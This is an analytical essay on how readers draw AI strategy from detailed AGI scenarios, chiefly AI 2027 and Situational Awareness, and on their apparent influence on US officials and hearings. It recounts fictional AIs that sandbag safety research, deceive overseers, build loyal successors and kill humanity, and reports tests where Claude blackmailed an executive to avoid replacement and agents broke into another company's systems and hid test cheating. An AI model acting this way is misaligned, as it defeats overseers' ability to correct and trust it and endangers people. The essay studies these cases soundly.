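# Drawing grand strategy from a few detailed AGI scenarios

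## The detailed AGI stories and the strategies read from them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, though authors differ on the exact threshold. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Since 2024, a few writers have published long, concrete accounts of how both could arrive within a few years, and some readers have looked to those accounts for guidance on grand strategy, a state's overall choice of ends and means. For AI, that choice is chiefly whether to race for the technology, restrain it, or bargain over it with rivals.

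The best known of these accounts, AI 2027, appeared in April 2025. It is a narrative scenario, meaning a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future with named actors and events. Ten months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, had published Situational Awareness, a series of essays in which he argues that one particular path is likely and recommends a policy for it.

### What happens in AI 2027

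*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to 2030. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is also fictional, to avoid singling out real firms. The first AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain concentrates on models that are good at AI research, and by early 2026 its Agent-1 makes algorithmic progress 50 percent faster, so a week's work yields what would have taken a week and a half without AI.

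AI 2027 calls this figure the progress multiplier, and the plot depends on its growth. It is 3 with Agent-2 in January 2027, 4 with Agent-3 in March, 10 by June, 25 by August and about 50 with Agent-4 in September. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 estimates account for about half of AI progress. The other half comes from added computing power ("compute"), which keeps growing at its ordinary rate, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

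Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. It may be fast (months) or slow (many years). In the race ending of AI 2027 it takes nine months:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The best human coder's job in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
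| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | December 2027 |

The authors estimated each gap by judging how long the step would take if only humans worked on the software, then shortening that time to account for the AI help available at that stage.

Meanwhile China, with about 12 percent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026, begins merging its AI researchers into one effort under DeepCent. In February 2027 its spies steal the weights of Agent-2, the learned numbers that let anyone with a copy run the model. In an appendix's account of the theft, twenty-five servers each leak about 4 percent of a 2.5-terabyte file, and the active part of the operation takes under two hours. The US retaliates with cyberattacks that do no serious damage. By August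 DeepCent is two months behind, and China's overtures about arms control have failed. The White House has contingency plans for taking over trailing companies' datacenters and bombing Chinese ones.

The next model, Agent-4, is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its developers wrote down. OpenBrain's training rewarded success at hard tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. The evidence of misalignment is suggestive but not conclusive. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when testers add random noise to the model, as if it had been holding back, and probes of its internal activity pick up thoughts of deception and takeover during unrelated work. In October 2027 a whistleblower gives the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. The government sets up a joint Oversight Committee with OpenBrain, and the committee has to decide whether the company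 should keep using Agent-4 with DeepCent two months behind. This vote is the story's branch point, where it splits into two versions. The count is 6–4 in both, with opposite results.

In the race ending, the committee votes to continue. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. China, three months behind and frightened, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause. The President turns it down because America is winning. In 2028 Agent-5 spreads through the economy and the armed forces, and by the end of the year AI-run factories in both countries are making a million robots a month. The American and Chinese AIs then propose a peace under which both nations replace their systems with a shared one, Consensus-1. Both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals. In mid-2030 it releases biological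 weapons that kill almost everyone, and drones kill the survivors.

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, and questions isolated copies until their lies contradict one another. This gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, which makes it less capable. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. The researchers learn from its reasoning how training went wrong, and in January 2028 they have an aligned model, Safer-2.

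This slowdown lasts only a few months but erases OpenBrain's lead. To protect the company's position, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20 to 50 percent. The President also considers a deal with China but chooses an all-out race. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and is aligned, although the people overseeing it cannot be sure of that. China's AI is misaligned and betrays its own government in a secret bargain with the American AI. By about 2030, a bloodless coup has brought down the Chinese Communist Party, and countries are joining a world government that has United Nations branding but is controlled by the United States. People survive, most of them comfortably, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials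 controls the AIs. An appendix leaves open whether the committee ever gives up that power.

### Who wrote it, and how

AI 2027 was the first major release of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, according to its *About Us* page. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which correctly predicted several later developments. Eli Lifland is a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen founded an AI policy group, and Romeo Dean was a Harvard student who handled compute and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

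Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked what would happen next and wrote that until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over many times. They drew on comments from more than 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are facilitated games in which people play governments, companies or AIs and their moves produce the story.

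Lifland and his coauthors wrote the race ending first and say they were not steering toward it. They added the other branch to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said they tried for a while to write a good ending that would still work if solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made one realistic. The hopeful branch they published therefore depends on a short slowdown being enough to solve alignment.

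The scenario includes some unlikely events to keep the story from being too normal. Lifland gave the example of a wild event with a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always chooses the most likely course will never include it. Yet if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event in the sixty months from mid-2025 to mid-2030 is 1 − 0.97^60, or about 84 percent. Lifland thought afterwards that the scenario probably included too few unlikely events.

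The story has five research supplements, on compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The plot only partly follows their numbers. The compute forecast came early and was used directly in the scenario. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the main events by a year would have required extensive rewriting. According to Lifland, they somewhat influenced the spacing of the milestones and otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

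### Why a story set in 2027 is not a bet on 2027

Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 when work on the first draft of *AI 2027* began in January 2024, meaning he thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive by then. By publication his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 in the title because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely one, "and because it would be annoying to change".

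Mode and median come apart whenever a distribution is lopsided, and forecasts of a new technology usually are. It cannot arrive before today, but it can arrive decades late or never. A small example with invented numbers:

| AGI arrives in | Chance | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
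| 2030 | 10% | 62% |
| 2031 | 8% | 70% |
| 2032–2040 | 20% | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | |

The year 2027 has the highest probability of any single year, so it is the mode. The cumulative probability first passes 50 percent in 2029, so 2029 is the median. Someone with these beliefs can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year for AGI to arrive while thinking there is a 75 percent chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year.

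### Aschenbrenner's single path

Situational Awareness is 165 pages long, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). It has dates and a loose plot, but does not branch into alternative storylines. It uses "AGI", as Kannegieter (2024) explains it, to mean AI that can do and automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level.

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) begins with trend lines. Training compute grows roughly threefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency improves at about the same rate, for a combined gain of roughly tenfold a year. Adding the gains from turning chatbots into agents, Aschenbrenner expects a jump by 2027 as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and finds AGI by then "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of AGIs could then compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He argues that the resulting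 superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that American labs guard their secrets so badly that China could take it from them.

Aschenbrenner expects a government AGI project, "The Project", to follow by 2027 or 2028. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he says his main claim is descriptive, that this will happen whether anyone likes it or not. But he also recommends The Project there, calling it the only sane option available and arguing that an early start is better than a late one. In the closing chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, he adds that America must lead and therefore cannot simply pause. He admits to large error bars in that chapter but still presents the series as the "single most likely scenario" for the decade.

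People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and the idea reached the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's essays, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure such an effort. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended one.

### From story to strategy

Both works describe AGI around 2027, automated AI research soon after, Chinese theft from American labs, a contest in which months matter, and a government that steps in. But they point readers toward different strategies. Aschenbrenner fears that startups will develop superintelligence or that China will get it first, and he wants a national project to win the race with enough of a lead to use some of it for safety work. In AI 2027, a government-backed race kills everyone. Yet its slowdown ending,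 which a reader might take as the case for restraint, includes something much like Aschenbrenner's national project, since Washington merges the leading labs and keeps them ahead of China.

The authors of AI 2027 say that neither ending is a recommendation. A reader can still draw one from it, as from any story of this kind. The short form of the inference is that the story is detailed and credible, that in it policy X leads to disaster and policy Y to survival, and that a state should therefore adopt Y. Written out with its unstated steps, and with the places where each could fail, it goes like this:

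1. The story is detailed and credible. Many plausible steps may still add up to an improbable whole, and the detail may itself be what makes the story convincing.
2. The real future will therefore resemble it closely enough to guide policy. The dates could be wrong, or a different kind of future could arrive.
3. In the story, X leads to disaster and Y to survival. The authors chose both the branch point and the endings, so the branches may not show how likely each outcome is, and there may be policies besides X and Y.
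4. The choice of policy is what made the difference. Some other assumption might have done the work, such as an alignment problem that yields to a few months' effort.
5. Therefore the state should adopt Y. It has to choose before it knows which future it is in, and Y may do badly in the others.

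## Establish what the authors claim for the story

Readers need to know what the authors meant a story to be before they can judge whether it is credible. A dated account of the future could be a forecast of roughly what the authors expect, or an illustration of one way things might go, with no claim that they probably will. It could also be a warning, written in the hope of preventing what it describes, or a recommendation, which depicts the course the authors want others to take. A forecast is wrong if events go differently, but an illustration only has to be possible. If a warning works, the events it describes won't happen. A recommendation can be bad advice even if everyone follows it and the story comes true.

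One text can be several of these at once. Aschenbrenner both predicts and recommends a government AGI project in the same chapter. AI 2027 takes more work to classify because its authors described its status in many places, including the front page, footnotes, appendices and interviews.

### The authors' labels

On the front page of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their "best guess" and say their goal is predictive accuracy. They add that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation". In a footnote, they say that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping for a self-fulfilling prophecy. They deny doing this and say they hope the events they depict will not happen, which makes the scenario a warning in at least that sense, as well as a forecast.

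They also call the task impossible. They write that predicting how superhuman AI in 2027 would go is like predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, except that past cases help even less. They still think the attempt is worthwhile, as it is for the US military to game out a conflict over Taiwan. Planners run such games to find questions they had missed, and do not usually expect a real war to follow the same course. Kokotajlo and colleagues claim this benefit for their scenario too. A scenario can raise such questions even if its predictions turn out to be wrong.

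The strength of the forecast also varies from one part of the story to another, as Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in the appendices:

| Part of AI 2027 | What the authors claim for it |
|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | The best-grounded part, based largely on extending straight trend lines for compute, algorithms and benchmark scores |
| 2027, up to superintelligence | Roughly their median guess for the pace, but up to five times slower or faster is plausible |
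| Strategies of AIs that outclass people | Guesses, like predicting the moves of a much better chess player |
| Race ending | The continuation that seemed most plausible to them, including many choices they do not endorse |
| Slowdown ending | Their best guess at how people could stay in control from the same branch point, on optimistic technical assumptions |

In the story, AIs take about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at every task. The fivefold range for 2027 therefore runs from about ten weeks (five times faster) to about five years (five times slower). A government with ten weeks can do little except carry out plans it already has. Five years is longer than a presidential term and long enough to negotiate a treaty or build new institutions.

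The authors have described the date in at least three ways. In an interview quoted in The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), Kokotajlo said "we predict" that AIs will be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". At launch, Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean about a one-in-five chance of events moving at least that fast. In November 2025 the team added a note to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they do not know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their modal year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

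A reader of the newspaper alone would reasonably have thought Kokotajlo's odds for 2027 were above 50 percent, but his own median put them below that. When an author's statements differ, a written one that specifies mode or median is a better guide than an interview quote.

### The standard of plausibility

Lifland's AXRP interview of August 2026 gives the fullest account of the team's aims. They wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Lifland said that vague statements are more likely to be true, but that specific ones are worth making even when each is unlikely, because they force people to think events through. On the most important points, including misalignment and government involvement, the team tried to write what they thought was most likely. They then filled in many details they knew were individually improbable. Lifland added that they never worked out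 exactly what they were optimizing for.

This standard compares the story with other equally detailed stories and sets no minimum probability. An expert asked to name the complete finishing order of an eight-horse race has 40,320 possible orders to choose from, so even the best available pick could have well under a 1 percent chance of being right. Similarly, AI 2027 could be the most plausible story at its level of detail that anyone could have written in 2025 and still be very unlikely to happen as told.

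For the sake of detail, the team forced themselves to choose exact goals for the AIs, though Lifland said these are very hard to predict. In the story, the AIs come to value knowledge, influence and other things useful for almost any purpose as ends in themselves. Lifland thought the team had given this a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%", but could not remember exactly.

That figure is not reassuring, because the remaining 80 or 90 percent covers every other possibility, including AIs with different misaligned goals as well as aligned ones. Misalignment in general was one of the big points on which the authors wrote what they thought most likely.

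Lifland worried that choosing the most likely event at every step leaves the story with too few surprises. But he noted that if the story includes a particular surprise, critics can point out that it is very unlikely. In one place the authors left the event unspecified. In February 2027, AI rises to second place on the administration's list of priorities, and a footnote explains that first place belongs to whatever crisis is happening at the time, perhaps an arms buildup around Taiwan, a war in the Middle East or political upheaval at home. So although the plot has no major outside shock, the authors aren't forecasting that none will happen, and the story doesn't support a strategy that works only if nothing else goes wrong in 2027.

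### A checklist for single claims

The story's status changes from part to part, and sometimes within a sentence, so it is safer to check each important claim separately. Three questions cover most cases, and the answer to more than one may be yes for the same claim.

1. Have the authors given this claim a probability? It has to be a chance that the claim is true, and it has to apply to this claim rather than to a broader or narrower one.
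2. Is it a placeholder? The authors may have needed something specific and had little reason to prefer their choice to the alternatives.
3. Do the authors hope it will prove false? If so, nobody should read it as something they want, and if it fails to happen, the warning may have worked.

Near the start of the story, Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast how AI agents will score on two benchmarks in mid-2025. They forecast 65 percent on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which a typical skilled non-expert scores 70 percent, and 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding. The percentages are scores, not probabilities, and the authors do not state how likely the agents are to reach them. The authors call the numbers forecasts, so they are not placeholders, and nothing suggests that they hope to be wrong.

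Scores like these are among the easiest claims in AI 2027 to check, but they are of little use for grand strategy. An accurate score for 2025 is only weak evidence about whether a president would turn down a treaty in late 2027. A missed prediction is also hard to interpret. In Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, a conversation about AI 2027 with the researcher Saffron Huang, the host Jessica Dai expects that if a predicted event failed to happen on time, the authors would reply that the general trend still held. That reply could be perfectly good, but it is hard to tell from an excuse unless the authors state a margin of error beforehand.

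In the story, the Department of Defense begins contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber operations, data analysis and research. According to a footnote, the contract is an Other Transaction Authority agreement, a flexible alternative to ordinary procurement, with a high-priority rating. The authors are "not at all confident" that this arrangement is the most likely one and say they chose it for concreteness, so the type of contract is a placeholder. They meant the growing tie between Washington and the leading company as a serious claim, because government involvement is one of the points they tried to get right.

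The third passage is the discovery in September 2027 that Agent-4 is working against its developers. The only probability for Agent-4's goals is a rough one that Lifland recalled sixteen months after publication. The goals are also partly a placeholder. In an appendix, the authors call them one specific hypothesis, chosen "in the spirit of concreteness", and say it is quite plausible that an AI like Agent-4 would care about people to some extent. They also plainly hope that nothing like this happens.

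The discovery is a separate claim, and the authors give it no probability. They write in a footnote that it is "very plausible" such scheming would go unnoticed. This matters for anyone drawing a strategy from the story, because the choice at the branch point exists only if the evidence turns up in time. Otherwise there is no memo to leak and no vote on whether to slow down.

Huang complains in Reboot that it is hard to tell what the authors "throw their weight behind". She says they advertise their forecasting record and research, then add that they are not wedded to the scenario. The three passages partly support her complaint. The authors labeled many of their claims, often candidly, but the labels are scattered across footnotes and appendices, and the only probability for anything in these passages comes from a podcast.

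In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that many people seem to have missed the research supplements, which he says turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a "research-backed debate contribution". The supplements contain probability distributions, for instance for the arrival of superhuman coders. But the plot only partly follows their numbers, so a reader cannot simply attach a probability from a supplement to the matching event in the story.

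### What a disclaimer can do

An official who cites AI 2027 in support of the policies in its slowdown ending would be wrong to say that its authors recommend them. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending and that their own recommendations will be quite different. They do endorse some of the choices, and give as an example that slowing down is better than racing. The official can fairly attribute that preference to them, but not the slowdown ending as a whole, which includes the merger of the American labs and the later all-out race with China.

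The official might argue instead that a race would probably end as it does in the story, and that the country should therefore slow down. The disclaimer has no bearing on this argument, because the official is using the story as evidence for their own recommendation. A hydrologist who forecasts a flood can add that the forecast is not advice to evacuate, and residents may still decide to leave because of it. Whether they should depends on how likely the flood is and what they would lose by leaving. AI 2027 even invites this use by naming predictive accuracy as its goal.

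Other statements by the authors do weaken the argument. They describe the story as one of many possible futures, admit that much of it is guesswork, and say they are not particularly attached to it. These statements are about confidence, while "not a recommendation" is about policy, and it is easy to run the two together. A reader who does so may discount the forecast merely because the authors decline to give advice. (Whether labels of either kind loosen a vivid story's hold on its readers is a separate, psychological question.)

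Readers who work in government can also misread the story because some of them are, in effect, characters in it. When the fictional President refuses a treaty because America is winning, the authors are predicting what a president would do. That prediction doesn't give a real president a reason to refuse. A real president would need to know what would happen if the United States accepted, and neither ending covers that case.

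Denying the intention to create a self-fulfilling prophecy also doesn't prevent one. Huang raised this objection publicly, and she reports Kokotajlo's reply in Reboot. He said that the team did not expect to influence events that much, and that their later policy proposals would make more sense once people understood where things were heading by default. Huang thinks he probably underrates his influence and wonders why the team did not hold the scenario back until the proposals were ready. Her argument is stronger, at least on the logic. The authors' hopes don't affect how a government will react, and a government that reads about a close race with China may decide to speed up its own AI development. The words "by default" also limit what the story can be evidence for. It describes a world in which nobody changes course because of AI 2027, and its probabilities may no longer hold once a government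 acts on it.

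## What policymakers took from AI 2027

Within two months of its publication, AI 2027 had a reader near the top of the US government. Vice President JD Vance said so himself in May 2025, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Whether the scenario changed what Vance or any other official thought or did is much harder to establish, partly because people use the word "influence" for at least four different things:

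| Grade of influence | What it would take to show it |
|---|---|
| Read | The official, or someone who would know, says so |
| Cited | The official names the work in a speech, hearing or document |
| Argued from | The official uses something particular to the story as a reason for a position |
| Acted on | A decision comes out differently because of the story |

The grades don't have to come in this order. A senator can base an argument on a staffer's summary of a scenario's plot without having read the scenario or knowing its name. An official can also cite a work only to dismiss it.

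Luisa Rodriguez said in her introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo that something like a million people visited the scenario's website in the first few weeks. That figure doesn't show how many of them finished the very long text or worked in government.

### Vance on whether America could pause

Douthat (2025) interviewed the vice president in Rome just after the inauguration of Pope Leo XIV for *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, and turned to AI near the end. Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", though he had not listened to the episode. Neither man named AI 2027, but there is little doubt that Vance meant it, because the podcast's previous guest was Kokotajlo. The *Times* had published that interview six days earlier as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025).

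Vance's own expectations for AI were very different from those in AI 2027. He compared AI to the cash machine, which people had expected to put bank tellers out of work, and said there are more tellers today than when the machine was introduced. He thought truck drivers might end up with better hours and higher wages. When Douthat pointed out that this implied a relatively slow pace of change, Vance agreed. He worried about teenagers growing attached to chatbots, young people no longer dating, and a collapse of cybersecurity that could make bank accounts unsafe, but he did not mention AIs that pursue goals of their own.

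Douthat then asked whether the government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and mentioned the arms race. Vance replied that he didn't know. If the United States paused and China did not, he said, Americans might be "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". He added that the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership on AI, and that he hoped the Church would.

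Vance had read AI 2027, in which racing kills almost everyone, yet when the subject of a pause came up he thought of China. Anyone who wanted the story to build support for slowing down could find this discouraging. The plot may even encourage his response by putting Beijing two months behind at the moment of decision, which makes any delay look dangerous. An official who has to choose between pausing and beating China will nearly always choose the latter. On this view, the story reinforced the case for racing.

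The more hopeful interpretation is that AI 2027 helped make it possible for the vice president to discuss a pause. For over a decade, officials in Washington had treated almost every emerging technology as something in which America must lead China. Someone who had absorbed only that view would have said no to a pause. Vance said he didn't know, and his doubt was about whether China would pause too, which diplomacy and verification could in principle settle.

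Vance's words fit the hopeful interpretation a little better, since "I don't know" is not a refusal. But the interviewer raised the subject, so little credit for that can go to the scenario. The discouraging interpretation has a problem too, because the danger Vance described is not the one in the scenario. Someone arguing from the race ending would worry that Washington might refuse a treaty, as it does there, or that America's own AI might be the threat. Vance feared AI under Chinese control, which is closer to Aschenbrenner's fear than to Kokotajlo's.

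Vance had also thought in terms of national rivalry well before he read AI 2027 or Aschenbrenner's work, if he read the latter at all. *Vance on China, Econ, and AI*, Welch's profile from the 2024 campaign, describes a candidate who wanted above all for the United States to be strong, mostly by rebuilding its industry, and who said that Europe's loss of industry had empowered China and Russia. The interview shows that Vance read AI 2027 but gives little reason to think he was basing his arguments on it.

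### The House hearing of June 2025

Five weeks later, members of Congress spent 100 minutes discussing racing and loss of control, but no one named AI 2027, its authors or its fictional companies. Even so, several exchanges in the transcript of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025) come close to the scenario's plot.

The chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by calling the AI contest with China a new Cold War. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* to illustrate a rogue AI army. He said nobody should release American or Chinese AGI until they know it is safe, and that he was drafting an AGI Safety Act. Jill Tokuda asked whether a loss of control in any country, including the United States, could produce an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. She had run out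 of time, so she requested written answers. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, raised the subject of AI systems that will soon do their own research and development, sometimes in ways people can't control. He asked how America could harness this and keep China from doing the same.

Mark Beall, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, went further than the other witnesses. Beall, who had helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, argued that the United States is in two races with China. The first is for commercial dominance, which he defined as an economic, military and geopolitical edge gained by using AI. He saw this as traditional great-power politics with new tools, and he wanted America to win. The second is the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people may lose control of such a system whoever builds it.

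For the commercial race, Beall wanted tighter export controls, deregulation and faster military adoption. For superintelligence, he asked Congress to set up a classified program to measure the risk of losing control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he would consider a narrow dialogue with Beijing about guardrails, provided the two sides could find ways to verify them. When asked for a red line, he named the point at which an AGI-level system can build its own successors.

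Beall's distinction is useful because "race" can refer to two contests with different payoffs. The country that wins the commercial race gains at its rival's expense, while a country that is first to build a superintelligence it can't control loses along with its rival. In the race ending of AI 2027, the American government acts as if it were in the commercial race and discovers its mistake too late.

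The two races are hard to separate because the same chips, companies and models serve both. Deregulation and rapid deployment would bring in money and computing power that labs could put into automating AI research, which is where Beall draws his red line. His partial answer was that what matters is America's speed relative to China's, so Washington can protect its lead by slowing China down. A larger lead would give the United States more time to stop at the red line, but wouldn't guarantee that anyone did.

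Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the committee that winning was necessary but not sufficient. He expected "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data center, by late 2026 or early 2027. That is very close to the scenario's date, but Clark presented it as his and his company's own expectation. He also described an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, sometimes tried to blackmail an executive who was about to replace it. He told Moran that you wouldn't want such a system to design its own successor. Agent-4 does this in the race ending, but Clark based his point on Anthropic's own tests.

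Members also argued about whether making AI safer would slow its development. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota thought it would. Clark disagreed, saying that seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defense think tank, sided with Johnson. He was more concerned that the country would hold itself back by worrying about everything that might go wrong, and he suspected that no similar conversation was going on in China.

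In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Zvi Mowshowitz singled out Moran's exchange as progress but complained of "way too much obsession with 'beat China'". That seems fair. Loss of control had become an acceptable subject for both parties, but most speakers treated it as another reason to stay ahead of China.

### The Manhattan Project recommendation

Representative Ritchie Torres told the same hearing that America should pursue AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project". Clark thought the analogy was only partly right, because private companies, not the government, had built the leading AI systems. A third speaker, Zach Nunn, called AI the Manhattan Project of this generation.

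The most explicit official call for an AGI race came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which recommended in November 2024 that Congress establish and fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. AI 2027, the best-known story about such a race, was published in April 2025, so it cannot have been the source of the recommendation.

Situational Awareness, which came out five months before the commission reported, is a more plausible source. But the timing and the resemblance don't show that the commissioners got the idea from it. The idea was already familiar in Silicon Valley, and Congress had created the commission to study competition with China, so it had reason to think about racing without reading the essays. Tracing the recommendation to Aschenbrenner would require a footnote, a draft, or a commissioner's account of where the idea came from.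 Without such evidence, we can safely say only that the recommendation came after the essays.

Even a proven link would count as "argued from" rather than "acted on", because Congress is free to ignore the commission's advice.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

When Kokotajlo himself testified on September 30, 2026, the senators had a real incident to discuss. In July, AI agents from OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Chris Painter of the evaluation group METR told the subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. He said roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, about 700 took part in the break-in, and the agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated on the test.

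Kokotajlo (2026) explained in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* why he expected worse. AI companies are trying to automate the whole process of AI research, and he gave them about a 50 percent chance of succeeding by the end of 2028. People would then be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AIs, relying on the AIs to explain what was going on. He argued that misalignment will also get harder to notice, because AIs increasingly recognize when they are being tested, their written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what they are doing, and they are getting good enough at hacking to hide what they have done.

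He asked that the government require far more openness from AI companies, since OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on site. He also asked that it make the companies move computing power away from automating research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested 10 percent as an example of a lower share.

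Kokotajlo's talk included much of the reasoning behind AI 2027, but he mentioned neither the scenario nor China. He described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and his remedy also concerned those two companies. An American regulator could impose it without a treaty.

According to Liu, Senator Gary Peters said that policymakers faced a dilemma, since slowing down could put America at a disadvantage if China set no similar limits. Senator Joni Ernst said that if America paused, China would not. Vance had worried about that possibility sixteen months earlier, but Ernst stated it as a fact. Senator Ruben Gallego questioned it, asking why a government that severely restricts the internet and social media would let rogue AI agents operate freely in an economy it controls so closely. His objection suggests that China might restrict such systems for its own reasons, though it doesn't show that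 Beijing would agree to a pause. Assuming that only Americans worry about losing control would mean overlooking the possibility that China might act on its own.

Another witness, Hobbhahn (2026), wrote in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* that concerns about scheming AI were no longer confined to thought experiments. Lawmakers' examples reflect this change. In 2025 a congressman played a film scene to illustrate rogue AI, but in 2026 his colleagues could question witnesses about a break-in.

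### The search for a decision

If any official has acted on AI 2027, some decision would have gone differently without it. Several proposals from the summer and fall of 2026 look like candidates at first because they would restrain AI or involve bargaining over it.

In August, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, based its argument on the recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar then proposed a ban on superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years, similar to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* connected that bill, too, with worries about rogue agents. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary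 Scott Bessent said the United States would propose a warning system for AI incidents to China. This is a small step toward the kind of arrangement that could answer Vance's question, but sharing news of accidents is much less than a mutual pause.

Kokotajlo and colleagues would presumably welcome some of this. But the incidents are enough to explain the kill switch and the ban, and nobody has publicly credited a scenario with any of the three. Alarming events also did not reliably lead to legislation. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) found that in early September, with half of Congress out of town, politicians were busy with other things and were not passing AI bills.

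### Why influence is hard to prove

People who argue that AI 2027 influenced policymakers usually point to officials' remarks that resemble it. The resemblance is weaker evidence if the official was likely to say the same thing anyway, and officials in Washington were very likely to talk about beating China with or without AI 2027.

An official who answers a question about pausing AI development by pointing to China gives only weak evidence that AI 2027 shaped their views. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that it did. Suppose also that 95 percent of the officials it influenced would give that answer, as would 90 percent of the rest. Hearing the answer should then raise the investigator's estimate only to about 31 percent, which is (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.90).

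A more unusual remark would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the official warned about a rival that was two months behind and had a stolen copy of the leading model. If 20 percent of officials influenced by the story would say this, but only 1 percent of others would, the same calculation would give about a 90 percent chance that the story had influenced the official. Nothing in Vance's interview or the 2025 hearing is that distinctive. Moran's question about AIs doing their own research comes closest, but he could have got the idea from AI companies, which discuss it openly.

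Short timelines also reached Congress by other routes, so a lawmaker could start worrying about 2027 without having read a scenario. *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, quoted the heads of the leading labs. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during the current president's term.

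AI 2027 also tried to predict how officials would reason, which makes its influence on them harder to judge. If a senator in 2026 sounds like a character in the story, that may be because the scenario predicted senators' reasoning correctly.

### The authors' own verdict

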